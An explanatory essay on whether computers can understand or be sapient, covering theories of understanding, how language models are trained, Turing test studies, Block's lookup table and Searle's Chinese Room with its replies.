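# Can a Computer Be Sapient? Statistical Computation, Understanding and Wisdom

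## What the question means and how language models compute

Sapience is the capacity to understand, reason and judge, and in its fuller sense it includes wisdom. Whether a computer could have it is an old question in the philosophy of mind. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of computer science, asked in 1950 whether a machine can think, and for decades afterwards the machines under discussion mostly followed rules that programmers had written by hand. People now argue about language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Engineers build these by statistical computation, fitting billions of adjustable numbers to regularities in an enormous body of text instead of writing out the rules. People disagree about whether a machine that works this way can understand anything, and whether it could be wise.

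### Sapience, sentience and intelligence

Sentience, the capacity to feel or to have experiences, is different from sapience. A dog in pain is sentient, however good or poor its judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* treats felt qualities as crucial to sentience and intentionality as central to intelligence. Intentionality means being about something, as a thought about Paris is about Paris, and has little to do with intending.

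Philosophers disagree on whether thought and feeling can exist without each other. Anyone who says that computers cannot really think because they feel nothing is assuming that thoughts can be about something only if the thinker can feel. Descartes assumed roughly the reverse when he argued that animals do not feel because they do not think. Aristotle held that the lower animals feel without thinking, and Christian orthodoxy perhaps allows that God and the angels think without feeling. So even if a machine feels nothing, we would need an argument connecting feeling to sapience before concluding anything about whether it is sapient.

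Intelligence is a looser word. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, defined the field's aim as making machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. A chess program meets that standard, though nobody thinks it understands what a game is. "Weak AI" is the claim that machines can act intelligently in this sense, and few people now deny it. "Strong AI", a term from the philosopher John Searle, is the much bolder claim that running the right program is enough for having a mind. Strong AI does not require all human thought to be computation. Even if all thought is computation, the computers people build might not think, because they might run the wrong kind of computation.

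Much of the support for strong AI comes from functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does in a system, not by what the system is made of. For example, wet pavements and weather reports cause the belief that it is raining, and that belief, together with a wish to stay dry, leads a person to look for an umbrella. For a functionalist, any inner state that plays this role is that belief, whether it occurs in neurons or silicon. Functionalism leaves open whether any existing program has the right organisation, so a functionalist can still think that today's machines understand nothing.

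The question of whether a computer can be sapient therefore combines three questions, and people answering different ones often seem to contradict each other. The first is whether the machine behaves as if it understood, which can be tested. The second is whether it does understand, which depends on what understanding is and whether behaving that way is enough. The third is whether it could be wise, with good judgement about what matters and what to do, even where calculation can't settle the question. A machine might explain inheritance law correctly and still give bad advice on whether to sue one's brother. Some philosophers set a stricter standard for sapience, even apart from wisdom. Robert Brandom, for example, ties it to giving and asking for reasons.

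### What it is to understand something

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, usually introduce understanding by contrasting it with knowing facts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can know that it is raining just by opening her eyes, with no idea why or when it will stop. Understanding seems harder to acquire, and it isn't acquired one fact at a time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but understands very little.

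The student lacks the connections. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between the pieces of information in a subject. Stephen Grimm, another epistemologist, takes the object of understanding to be something like a system, with parts that depend on one another. "Grasp" is a metaphor, and Grimm (2005) remarked in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* that writers usually leave its meaning to the imagination. He later answered that the mind has to be able to move around in the structure. Someone who understands an engine can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the rest, and a good mechanic can make sense of an engine she has never seen before.

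Alison Hills treats this ability as central to understanding and calls it cognitive control. Suppose a friend tells a man that giving to charity is right because people in great need have a claim on our help, and he believes it only on the friend's word. He has the correct reason but may have little sense of how it supports the conclusion. He may not see that the reason no longer applies if the money never reaches anyone in need, or that it might also require giving time. For Hills, understanding why requires being able to draw inferences like these. Together, these accounts give a workable definition: to understand a subject is to grasp how its parts are related, so that one can explain it and deal with new cases.

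Some philosophers doubt that the abilities involved in understanding are special. Emily Sullivan points out that plain knowledge takes ability too, since a person who knows that the traffic light is red must be able to notice when it changes. Kareem Khalifa thinks understanding takes no abilities beyond the ordinary skills of testing explanations. Grimm (2006) argued in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that understanding is a kind of knowledge. This debate matters for machines because philosophers standardly take knowledge to involve belief, and whether a computer has beliefs is disputed. Someone who accepts Grimm's view and holds that machines understand must therefore either show that machines have beliefs or replace belief with some other inner representation.

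Understanding also comes in degrees. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, describes a child who can say that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round. In a classroom, this counts as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun, but in an astrophysics seminar it doesn't, even though the child hasn't changed. The same must hold for a machine, and some of the disagreement about language models probably comes from people applying standards from different settings.

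Understanding also does not require being right about everything. Catherine Elgin gives the example of Copernicus, who believed that the Earth travels around the Sun in a circle. That claim is false and central to his theory, but he understood the motions of the planets better than earlier astronomers did. Other philosophers resist counting false central beliefs as part of understanding, but hardly anyone requires a person to make no mistakes, since no expert would meet that standard. Whether a machine's mistakes count against its understanding therefore depends on which mistakes they are.

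Feeling that you understand something is poor evidence that you do. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they are badly mistaken, and the philosopher Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Sentience is therefore mostly irrelevant to whether a computer understands, though perhaps not for every subject. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues discuss a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The mother means more than that the girl can't define the word. Grief may be similar. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience might be the only way to build an inner model of love, even if understanding love does not consist in having the experience. Feeling would then be a route to some kinds of understanding,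 but would not be needed to understand physics or grammar.

### Performance as evidence and performance as the thing itself

Chen and colleagues describe two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP returns the entry for that time from a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. On some test LOOK-UP is right 83 per cent of the time and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula leaves out air resistance, which is reflected in the measurements. Which program understands falling objects better depends heavily on how understanding is defined.

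Chen and colleagues distinguish ability-based views, which hold that performance wholly or partly constitutes understanding, from model-based views, which hold that performance is only evidence of it. Someone with an ability-based view can favour LOOK-UP, while someone with a model-based view can favour EQUATION because its internal structure captures how distance depends on time. The two can disagree in this way even if they agree on every test score.

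The ability-based view is less crude than the example suggests. Only EQUATION can answer a question about a time that is missing from LOOK-UP's table. If the ability that matters includes coping with new cases, as Hills's account suggests it should, then the ability-based view can also favor EQUATION. But any test is finite, so inferring a general ability from a run of good answers always goes beyond the evidence. That is a reason to examine a program's inner structure too, although a structure might match the world and still play no part in producing the answers. We would hesitate to credit a man with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if he constantly misapplied it, even if a scan showed the law somehow encoded in his brain.

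Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding depends on how it was acquired. Kvanvig imagines a reader with dyslexia whose misreadings of an error-filled history of the Comanche miraculously correct every error. He thinks this reader can come to understand the history. Several others, Grimm included, find it absurd that anyone could understand the world through that sort of luck. For a machine, the question is whether the right inner structure is enough, or whether that structure must also have come from the right kind of contact with its subject.

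Once we fix a definition of understanding, we can sometimes judge fairly confidently whether a computer meets it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that a system understands some property of a target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that current neural networks often do understand by this standard, though they fall short of the scientific ideal, partly because they unify their subject only weakly. Critics who think understanding requires more than a model that predicts well will not be persuaded, and the debate will have to return to the definition.

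The question is also clearer when it specifies the system and what that system is supposed to understand. "Do language models understand language?" could be about a whole type of machine, one particular trained model, or a model together with a search engine and the person typing the questions. The thing understood could be English syntax, the meanings of words, or people. Answering yes for one combination does not justify answering yes for another without further argument.

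### Counting words

The simplest statistical model of language, the n-gram model, estimates the next word by counting how often each candidate followed the last few words in a collection of text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the phrase "The best pet is a" as an example. Suppose the phrase occurs ten times in the collection, followed six times by "dog", three times by "cat" and once by "fish". The model divides each count by ten to get a probability.

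Researchers measure how good the probabilities are with a penalty of −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next.

| Next word | Count | Probability | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 6 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| cat | 3 | 0.3 | 1.74 |
| fish | 1 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| hamster | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The penalty is one bit for a word with a probability of one half, zero for a word with a probability of one, and larger for less probable words. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so the penalty for a text is the total of the penalties for its words.

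The average penalty over the ten occurrences is about 1.30 bits. If the model had given each of the three animals a probability of one third, the average would have been 1.58. Overconfident probabilities of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for each of the others would have given 1.52. No set of fixed probabilities does better on these ten cases than the true proportions. This average is usually called cross-entropy, and engineers still reduce it when they first train a language model.

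Counting fails because long strings of words rarely recur. The hamster in the table shows the problem on a small scale, where one unseen word makes the penalty infinite. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five words, and no library contains more than a tiny fraction of them. If "the finest pet for a small flat is a" never appeared in an n-gram model's training text, the model has no counts to use. Engineers can make it fall back on a shorter string such as "is a", but that string doesn't mention a pet, so almost any noun could follow.

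### From counts to a neural network

A neural network replaces the table with a long calculation. The text first goes through a step that cuts it into tokens, which are words or bits of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, show a common scheme that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as a position in a space with a great many dimensions. In a Transformer, the design that underlies modern language models, a series of layers then adjusts each vector in the light of the tokens around it. The vector for "bat" may start out with something of both the animal and the sports equipment in it, and lose the animal if "baseball" has occurred earlier. At the end the network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

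*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and the sum runs over all the tokens.

The calculation depends on the weights, the adjustable numbers that govern how the vectors combine. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training repeats one procedure an enormous number of times. The network assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the training program uses the actual next token to work out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the penalty. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty.

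In a toy example with only three words, "dog", "cat" and "fish", each word starts with a score of 0 and therefore a probability of one third. If the next word is "dog", the penalty is 1.58 bits. With this formula, training raises the score of the right word in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers each of the other scores in proportion to that word's own probability. With a step size of 1, the score for "dog" rises to 0.67 and the other two fall to −0.33. The probability of "dog" is then 0.58, and the penalty for it drops to 0.80 bits. A real network computes the scores from its weights, so the correction passes back through all the layers, and the steps are far smaller.

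The network uses the same weights for every sentence rather than storing a count for each phrase, so it can assign sensible probabilities to sentences that were not in its training data. If "finest" appears in much the same contexts as "best", training tends to give the two words similar vectors, and what the network learned from "the best pet is a" then also applies to "the finest pet is a". The network also gives "hamster" some probability as the next word, because "hamster" appears in many of the same contexts as "cat".

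To produce text, a separate procedure uses the probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. It can pick the most likely token every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same model may sound cautious in one product and erratic in another.

### What later training adds

Engineers first train the model to predict text from a large body of writing, a stage they call pretraining. They then train it on examples of instructions followed by good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the preferred ones more probable. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests, which is easier than collecting human ratings. The model writes out its working at length before answering,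 and training makes the kinds of working that led to success more probable.

Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, though people sometimes picture them as a polite mask over the original predictor. A model can also have separate filters around it, which its owner can remove, but the later training is not a filter of this kind.

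The later training also changes what the probabilities represent. After pretraining, a probability of 0.6 for "dog" estimates how often people wrote "dog" in that place. After long training with rewards for correct proofs, the probability of the next symbol no longer estimates how often people wrote it. It is closer to the model's tendency to choose that symbol. Lin still describes every step of a finished system as next-token prediction, which is right about the form of the output, but "prediction" is a little misleading as a description of what the probabilities now represent.

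Finally, a product can give the model tools. It treats some of the model's output as commands, for instance to search a database, and feeds the results back to the model as text. Lin's example is GeneGPT, an early system that let a language model consult genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. How much of that improvement we credit to the model depends on whether we mean the model alone or the model together with its tools.

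### Why a training task is not a mechanism

Language models are pretrained to predict the next word. The most common reason people give for denying that these models understand anything is that they only do this. Beckmann and Queloz stress that this describes the task but doesn't explain how the network performs it.

Suppose the training text is full of sums such as "37 + 48 = 85". One network might lower its penalty by storing the sums, and another by learning something like the method of carrying the one. Both could receive the same penalty on the sums in the text, because the penalty depends only on the output probabilities. The first network is like LOOK-UP and the second is like EQUATION, and we could tell them apart only by testing them on sums that the text did not contain or by inspecting their weights.

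Keller and Eisenmann support the same point with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection has a very simple objective, survival and reproduction, and it has led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The analogy shows that a simple objective can produce complex mechanisms, but not that it always does, since natural selection also produced much simpler animals, such as barnacles. There is good evidence that language models rely a fair amount on crude mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz cite research in which models reproduce passages of their training text word for word, rely on n-gram statistics, or exploit shallow correlations. They argue that the same models also contain more structured mechanisms, so a model might handle one task by rote and the next by something closer to a rule.

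A network cannot work only by storing strings, because it has no room for an entry for each of 3 × 10²³ five-word strings. One that handles new sentences must use some structure that sentences share. That structure includes similarities such as "finest" behaving like "best", and a network could use many such similarities without having what Kvanvig or Hills would call a grasp of the subject.

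## The Turing test, the giant lookup table and the Chinese Room

Philosophers were arguing about thinking machines long before anyone could build one that talked. They used thought experiments, in which they described an imaginary machine, asked whether it would understand anything, and drew a conclusion from the answer that seemed right. A philosopher can stipulate exactly how an imaginary machine works, which engineers can't do for a real language model. But the evidence from a thought experiment consists of people's reactions to a story, which vary from person to person.

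### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, told an early story of this kind in section 17 of his *Monadology* (1714). He imagined a machine built to think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. Leibniz said the visitor would find only parts pushing on other parts, and nothing that would explain a perception. He concluded that perception must belong to something simple, with no parts, and therefore not to a machine.

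The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that a visitor could take the same walk through an enlarged brain and would see at best squirts of neurotransmitter. Leibniz would have welcomed this, since he did not think any arrangement of matter could perceive. But anyone who believes that brains think must conclude that the visitor missed something. Similarly, a visitor to an enlarged pocket calculator would see moving electric charge but not recognize it as addition unless he already knew how engineers represent numbers by patterns of charge.

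Leibniz could reply that we can explain how moving charge amounts to addition, but nobody could ever explain how moving parts amount to a perception. That may be true, but walking through the mill gives us no reason to believe it. The passage is mainly about perception, so it bears on sentience at least as much as sapience.

### Turing's game and Lovelace's objection

Turing opened his 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, with the question "Can machines think?" He thought it too vague to be worth arguing about, so he replaced it with a question about a party game. In the game, a man and a woman answer an interrogator's typed questions from another room. The man pretends to be the woman, and the interrogator has to work out which is which. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In the version researchers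 now usually run, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes, but he did not offer that figure as the criterion for passing his test. People often say, mistakenly, that a machine passes if it fools 30 per cent of judges for five minutes.

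Turing trusted the game because we judge whether other people think by what they say and do, and he saw no good reason to hold a machine to a different standard. He also thought the game was hard, because an interrogator can ask about anything. His sample questions included a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a long sum.

Turing answered a series of objections, one of which bears directly on machines that learn. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing replied that she was describing the machines she had evidence about, and that she had not ruled out a different machine that could originate something. Another version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us.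 Turing replied that machines surprised him frequently, often because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought people overlooked this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

Surprise is a weak test, though, because dice can surprise us too. Turing gives a better answer at the end of the paper, where he proposes building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it. He expected that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it, which fairly describes the people who train language models. Nobody knows how to write down rules for producing a decent summary of a court judgment, so a model that produces one is doing something its makers did not know how to order it to do. A modified form of Lovelace's objection survives, which is that the model only rearranges what people have already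 written. Researchers can check this claim for particular outputs.

### Language models take the test

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provided the first good evidence of a machine passing the three-party test. Jones and Bergen had circulated the main results in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid participants online. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then chose which one was human. An interrogator who couldn't tell them apart would pick the program half the time.

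Some models got a minimal prompt, with instructions to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that they were human and background such as recent news. Others also got the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a check on the interrogators, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out keywords and turns them back into questions. The figures below, from 1,023 games, are the percentages of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human.

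| Program | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 |

With the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human considerably more often than they picked the actual human. They usually spotted ELIZA, so they weren't simply guessing. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa failed to match people overall, but interrogators identified them as machines only 64 and 62 per cent of the time. Those rates would have been enough to fulfil Turing's prediction, though about twenty-five years later than he expected.

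The five-minute games had a median of only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 205 new online participants and a fixed fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available. Over 396 games, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. The extra time did not help people tell the models apart from humans.

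Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the test in Finnish in May 2026, with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit. They expected the model to fail, because there is much less Finnish than English to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided. The sample is small, so the result is also compatible with judges who would identify the human nearly two thirds of the time in the long run.

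The Finnish study eases one worry about the American results, which is that the researchers had supplied the personality. Benjamin Bergen remarked in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT the same description of the game that the human players got and had it write its own role prompt. A later model can apparently work out at least some of this itself.

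It is much less clear that passing has anything to do with understanding. GPT-4.5 has the same weights with or without the persona and can presumably answer the same chemistry questions, yet the persona doubled its score. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some judged ELIZA to be human because its replies were rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. In the Finnish games, judges who relied on colloquial language were wrong more often than right.

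Interrogators in the American games reached some of their most accurate verdicts when they judged a witness human for *not* knowing something. Turing may have anticipated this, since the witness in his sample dialogue takes half a minute over the sum and gets it wrong. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, and that it should count as one kind of evidence about intelligence among others. That seems right. To seem as human as a real person for fifteen minutes, a program must keep track of a conversation, which is a real ability but far short of what Hills or Kvanvig mean by understanding a subject.

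### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even perfect judges would not fix the Turing test. He started with the gullibility of human judges. ELIZA was about two hundred lines of code. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it found the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about the father. Yet the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thought it silly to make a machine's intelligence depend on how easily people are fooled, so he removed the judge from the definition. His revised definition says that conversational intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He wrote "capacity" so that a paralysed person, or someone playing dumb, would still qualify.

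He then described a machine that has this capacity. A large team of programmers lists every hour-long typed conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep that party's lines consistent, the team might write them as Block's Aunt Bertha would have said them. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of those. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", although it will converse sensibly for an hour whatever the interrogator types.

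Unlike LOOK-UP, the program with the table of falling distances, Block's machine has no missing entries. Its table has a reply to anything a questioner could ask within the hour, so nobody could expose it by asking something new. If Block is right that the machine has no intelligence, then the ability to converse well is not sufficient for intelligence, and whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies. Block calls this view psychologism.

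Someone might object that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", because we normally judge intelligence by performance. He answers with the story of Jones, who impresses everybody by playing two chess grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other. When we find out, we take back our praise, and we don't think we have redefined any words. Block's machine likewise repeats what its programmers thought of, so if it makes a clever pun, one of them came up with it.

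Block also doesn't require intelligent beings to work as we do. He imagines that we trade and share films with Martians for years before psychologists discover that their minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to decide then that they aren't intelligent. His argument excludes only one kind of mechanism. It allows for machines that are intelligent because people built them to learn and solve problems. Block says their intelligence would be their own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped us develop it.

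The table would of course be absurdly large. Block assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He didn't mind, because he was attacking a definition, and a definition has to hold even in cases that could never occur. For the question of what a language model is, however, the size matters a great deal. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of strings of 100 tokens, about one short paragraph, is

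50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

A network with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even at one bit per entry, that is too few for a table of all 1.25 × 10¹⁴ strings of three tokens. A smaller table would store only one reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's half of the text multiplies the possibilities. It would still need about 10²³⁵ entries for 100 tokens, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so no language model is or ever will be Block's machine.

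This calculation rules out a complete table, but a model could still combine memorised passages with simple methods for stitching them together. Block anticipated this possibility. He noted that real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine might match most people with a modest number of stored conversations and "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. The table's size also doesn't show that every compact mechanism is intelligent.

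Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, described the task of intelligence as averting an exponential explosion of search. One could add to the definition that the sensible replies must come from a method that avoids this explosion. Block replied that anyone who makes this amendment concedes his point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also thought it arbitrary, since someone would soon find another unintelligent mechanism that met the new condition. Still, he dismissed the table because a person had already thought of every reply in it, and that isn't true of a language model when it answers a question nobody has asked before.

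### The Chinese Room

Block's argument leaves open whether some other program would be intelligent, but John Searle wanted to rule out every program. He was arguing against a group at Yale led by Roger Schank. The group had written programs that answered questions about simple stories, such as a visit to a restaurant, and claimed that the programs literally understood the stories.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in strings of symbols that, unknown to him, are questions. He looks up their shapes in the rulebook and follows its instructions to pass out other strings, which are good answers. To the people outside, there seems to be a Chinese speaker in the room, but Searle doesn't understand a word. He took the idea of a person running a program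 by hand from Turing, who in 1948 described a chess program for a "paper machine", in which a human operator follows written steps and needn't know that the symbols stand for chess moves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the narrow argument like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
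2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle also drew a broader conclusion, which doesn't mention Chinese or rooms:

1. Computer programs consist of syntax, that is, rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Minds have semantics: their thoughts mean something.
3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

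The room is meant to make it obvious that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, since Searle has all the syntax and still doesn't know what the symbols mean. Neither argument implies that machines can't think. Searle held that brains are machines, and that they think because of their biological causal powers. He thought an artificial mind would need causal powers equal to a brain's, and that a program alone couldn't supply them.

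In later work Searle said the conclusion was about consciousness as well as intentionality. The original case doesn't depend on consciousness, and it is better to keep the two apart. In the room, Searle can't say in English what any of the questions was about, and he couldn't pick out a hamburger if shown the Chinese word for one. If he lacked only a feeling of comprehension, we could dismiss the example, because that feeling is a poor guide to whether someone understands. But given what he can't do, Searle himself doesn't understand Chinese on any of the usual accounts of understanding.

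### The systems reply

The most common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though Searle doesn't. The system includes Searle, the rulebook, the stored symbols and the paper on which he records intermediate results. If someone asks it in Chinese what a hamburger is, it gives a good answer. On this view, Searle's role is like that of a computer's processor, which isn't expected to understand Chinese by itself.

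Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and the symbols, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who has defended Searle in several papers, thinks this defeats the systems reply.

Others think that memorising the rules changes very little. Jack Copeland compares Searle to someone catching a cricket ball. Parts of the catcher's brain solve difficult equations, though the catcher may be hopeless at mathematics. Similarly, something inside Searle's head might understand Chinese even though Searle doesn't. David Cole and Block compare the case to multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in the same head, neither of whom has access to what the other knows.

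Searle's answer therefore works only if any understanding in his head must be his own, which is close to the point in dispute. The systems reply has a similar gap. The only reason it offers to believe that the whole system understands is that the system answers well, and Searle accepted from the start that the room does so.

### The virtual mind reply

A more careful version replaces the claim that the *system* understands with the claim that running a program might create a new mind, distinct from both the operator and the collection of paper and rules. Marvin Minsky suggested it as soon as Searle's paper appeared, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, and Tim Maudlin and Cole later developed it. Video game characters are a rough analogy. A single console can run one character who is clever and speaks only Chinese and another who is dim and speaks only English, so neither set of traits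 can belong to the console.

Cole argues for this with an example conversation. Suppose that people outside the room ask in Chinese "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give Searle's height, address or breakfast, and his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If the answers come from a mind, it is somebody else's, so we can't infer from Searle's ignorance of Chinese whether that mind understands it. Cole adds that one program might answer in both Chinese and Korean, drawing on different memories in each language, while each answerer denies knowing the other's language. He takes that as behavioural evidence of two minds, neither of which could be identical with Searle.

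With the same weights, a language model can play an introverted teenager in one conversation and a patient tutor in the next. But two characters need not mean two minds. A single novelist can write a dialogue between people who know different things and disagree about everything. A program might also produce both characters' answers without having a mind at all.

The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the virtual mind reply. He imagines the whole population of India carrying out the program, and says it is very implausible that this would produce a disembodied understanding without affecting anyone's consciousness. Harnad similarly dismisses the reply as extravagant metaphysics. Both express disbelief without showing an error in Cole's reasoning. Cole has a good case that Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that nothing in the room understands it, but he hasn't shown that anything there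 does.

Other critics concede that the program in the room would not understand and propose changing the machine, for example by putting it in a robot that can see and handle hamburgers, or by having it simulate a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron.

### The other minds reply

We judge whether other people understand Chinese by what they say and do. If that evidence is good enough for people, it should be good enough for the room. This reply is close to Turing's own reason for proposing his game.

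Searle thought the other minds reply missed the point. He was asking what we attribute to people when we say they have minds, not how we know they have them. He thought the Chinese Room showed that having a mind couldn't be just running a program with the right outputs. His answer is fair if the room does show this, but it doesn't help us decide what to say about a machine whose workings we can't see.

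Block's table is more useful here because it shows when good conversation stops being evidence of understanding. With people, such conversation is normally strong evidence, because there is rarely another plausible explanation. Nobody has memorised an hour of replies to every possible remark. Once we learn that a speaker is reading from a list, the same conversation is no longer evidence. Other explanations are more plausible for a language model than for a person, because the model has trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, and a question that looks new to the examiner may not be new to the model. So it can be reasonable to accept an answer from a student as evidence of understanding but want further tests before accepting the same answer from a model. The double standard becomes unnecessary as the results of those tests come in. If aliens who had never read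 any human writing learned our languages and argued with us sensibly for years, it would be perverse to keep doubting that they understood.

### Whether the intuition is reliable

Other critics say that we shouldn't trust our reaction to the Chinese Room. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argued that Searle's story makes us take the point of view of the thing that carries out the program. We ordinarily say that people understand English, not that brains do. Asking whether the operator understands Chinese is looking for understanding at the wrong level, so we shouldn't expect to find it there. Cole made a similar point with a story in which each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it hard to believe that they produced somebody who understood English by squirting chemicals at one another, even though they did.

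Daniel Dennett objected that the story invites us to imagine something much too simple. We picture a man with a book, some slips of paper and perhaps a few minutes between answers. A language model with a hundred billion weights does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token it produces. A man doing one operation a second without stopping would need about 6,300 years to produce a single token. To memorise the program, as Searle proposes in his answer to the systems reply, he would have to learn a hundred billion numbers. We have no experience of anything like this, so we have little reason to trust our intuitions about whether it would amount to understanding.

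Searle could say, as Block did about his table, that size makes no difference to the principle. But we know exactly what Block's machine does at each step, however large the table is. It finds a matching line and reads out the next one. Searle says only that the rulebook works. It could be a copy of Block's table, or it could describe a program that keeps track of who is speaking, what they want and how hamburgers are made. Anyone who thinks that mechanism matters will want to know which it is before deciding whether the room understands.

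### Whether training makes a difference

Somebody wrote the rulebook in Searle's room, but engineers do not write the rules that a language model follows. This raises the question of whether the difference weakens Searle's argument.

Taken strictly, Searle's argument also applies to trained networks. A trained network runs as a program like any other, and the man in the room could do its arithmetic. He could even carry out the training by hand, adjusting each weight after each token of Chinese text. At the end he would have a very long list of numbers and would still not understand Chinese. Searle restated his position in 2010, writing that we can't get from the syntactical to the semantic "just by having the syntactical operations and nothing else". Training consists of more operations on symbols, so on his view it would not produce understanding.

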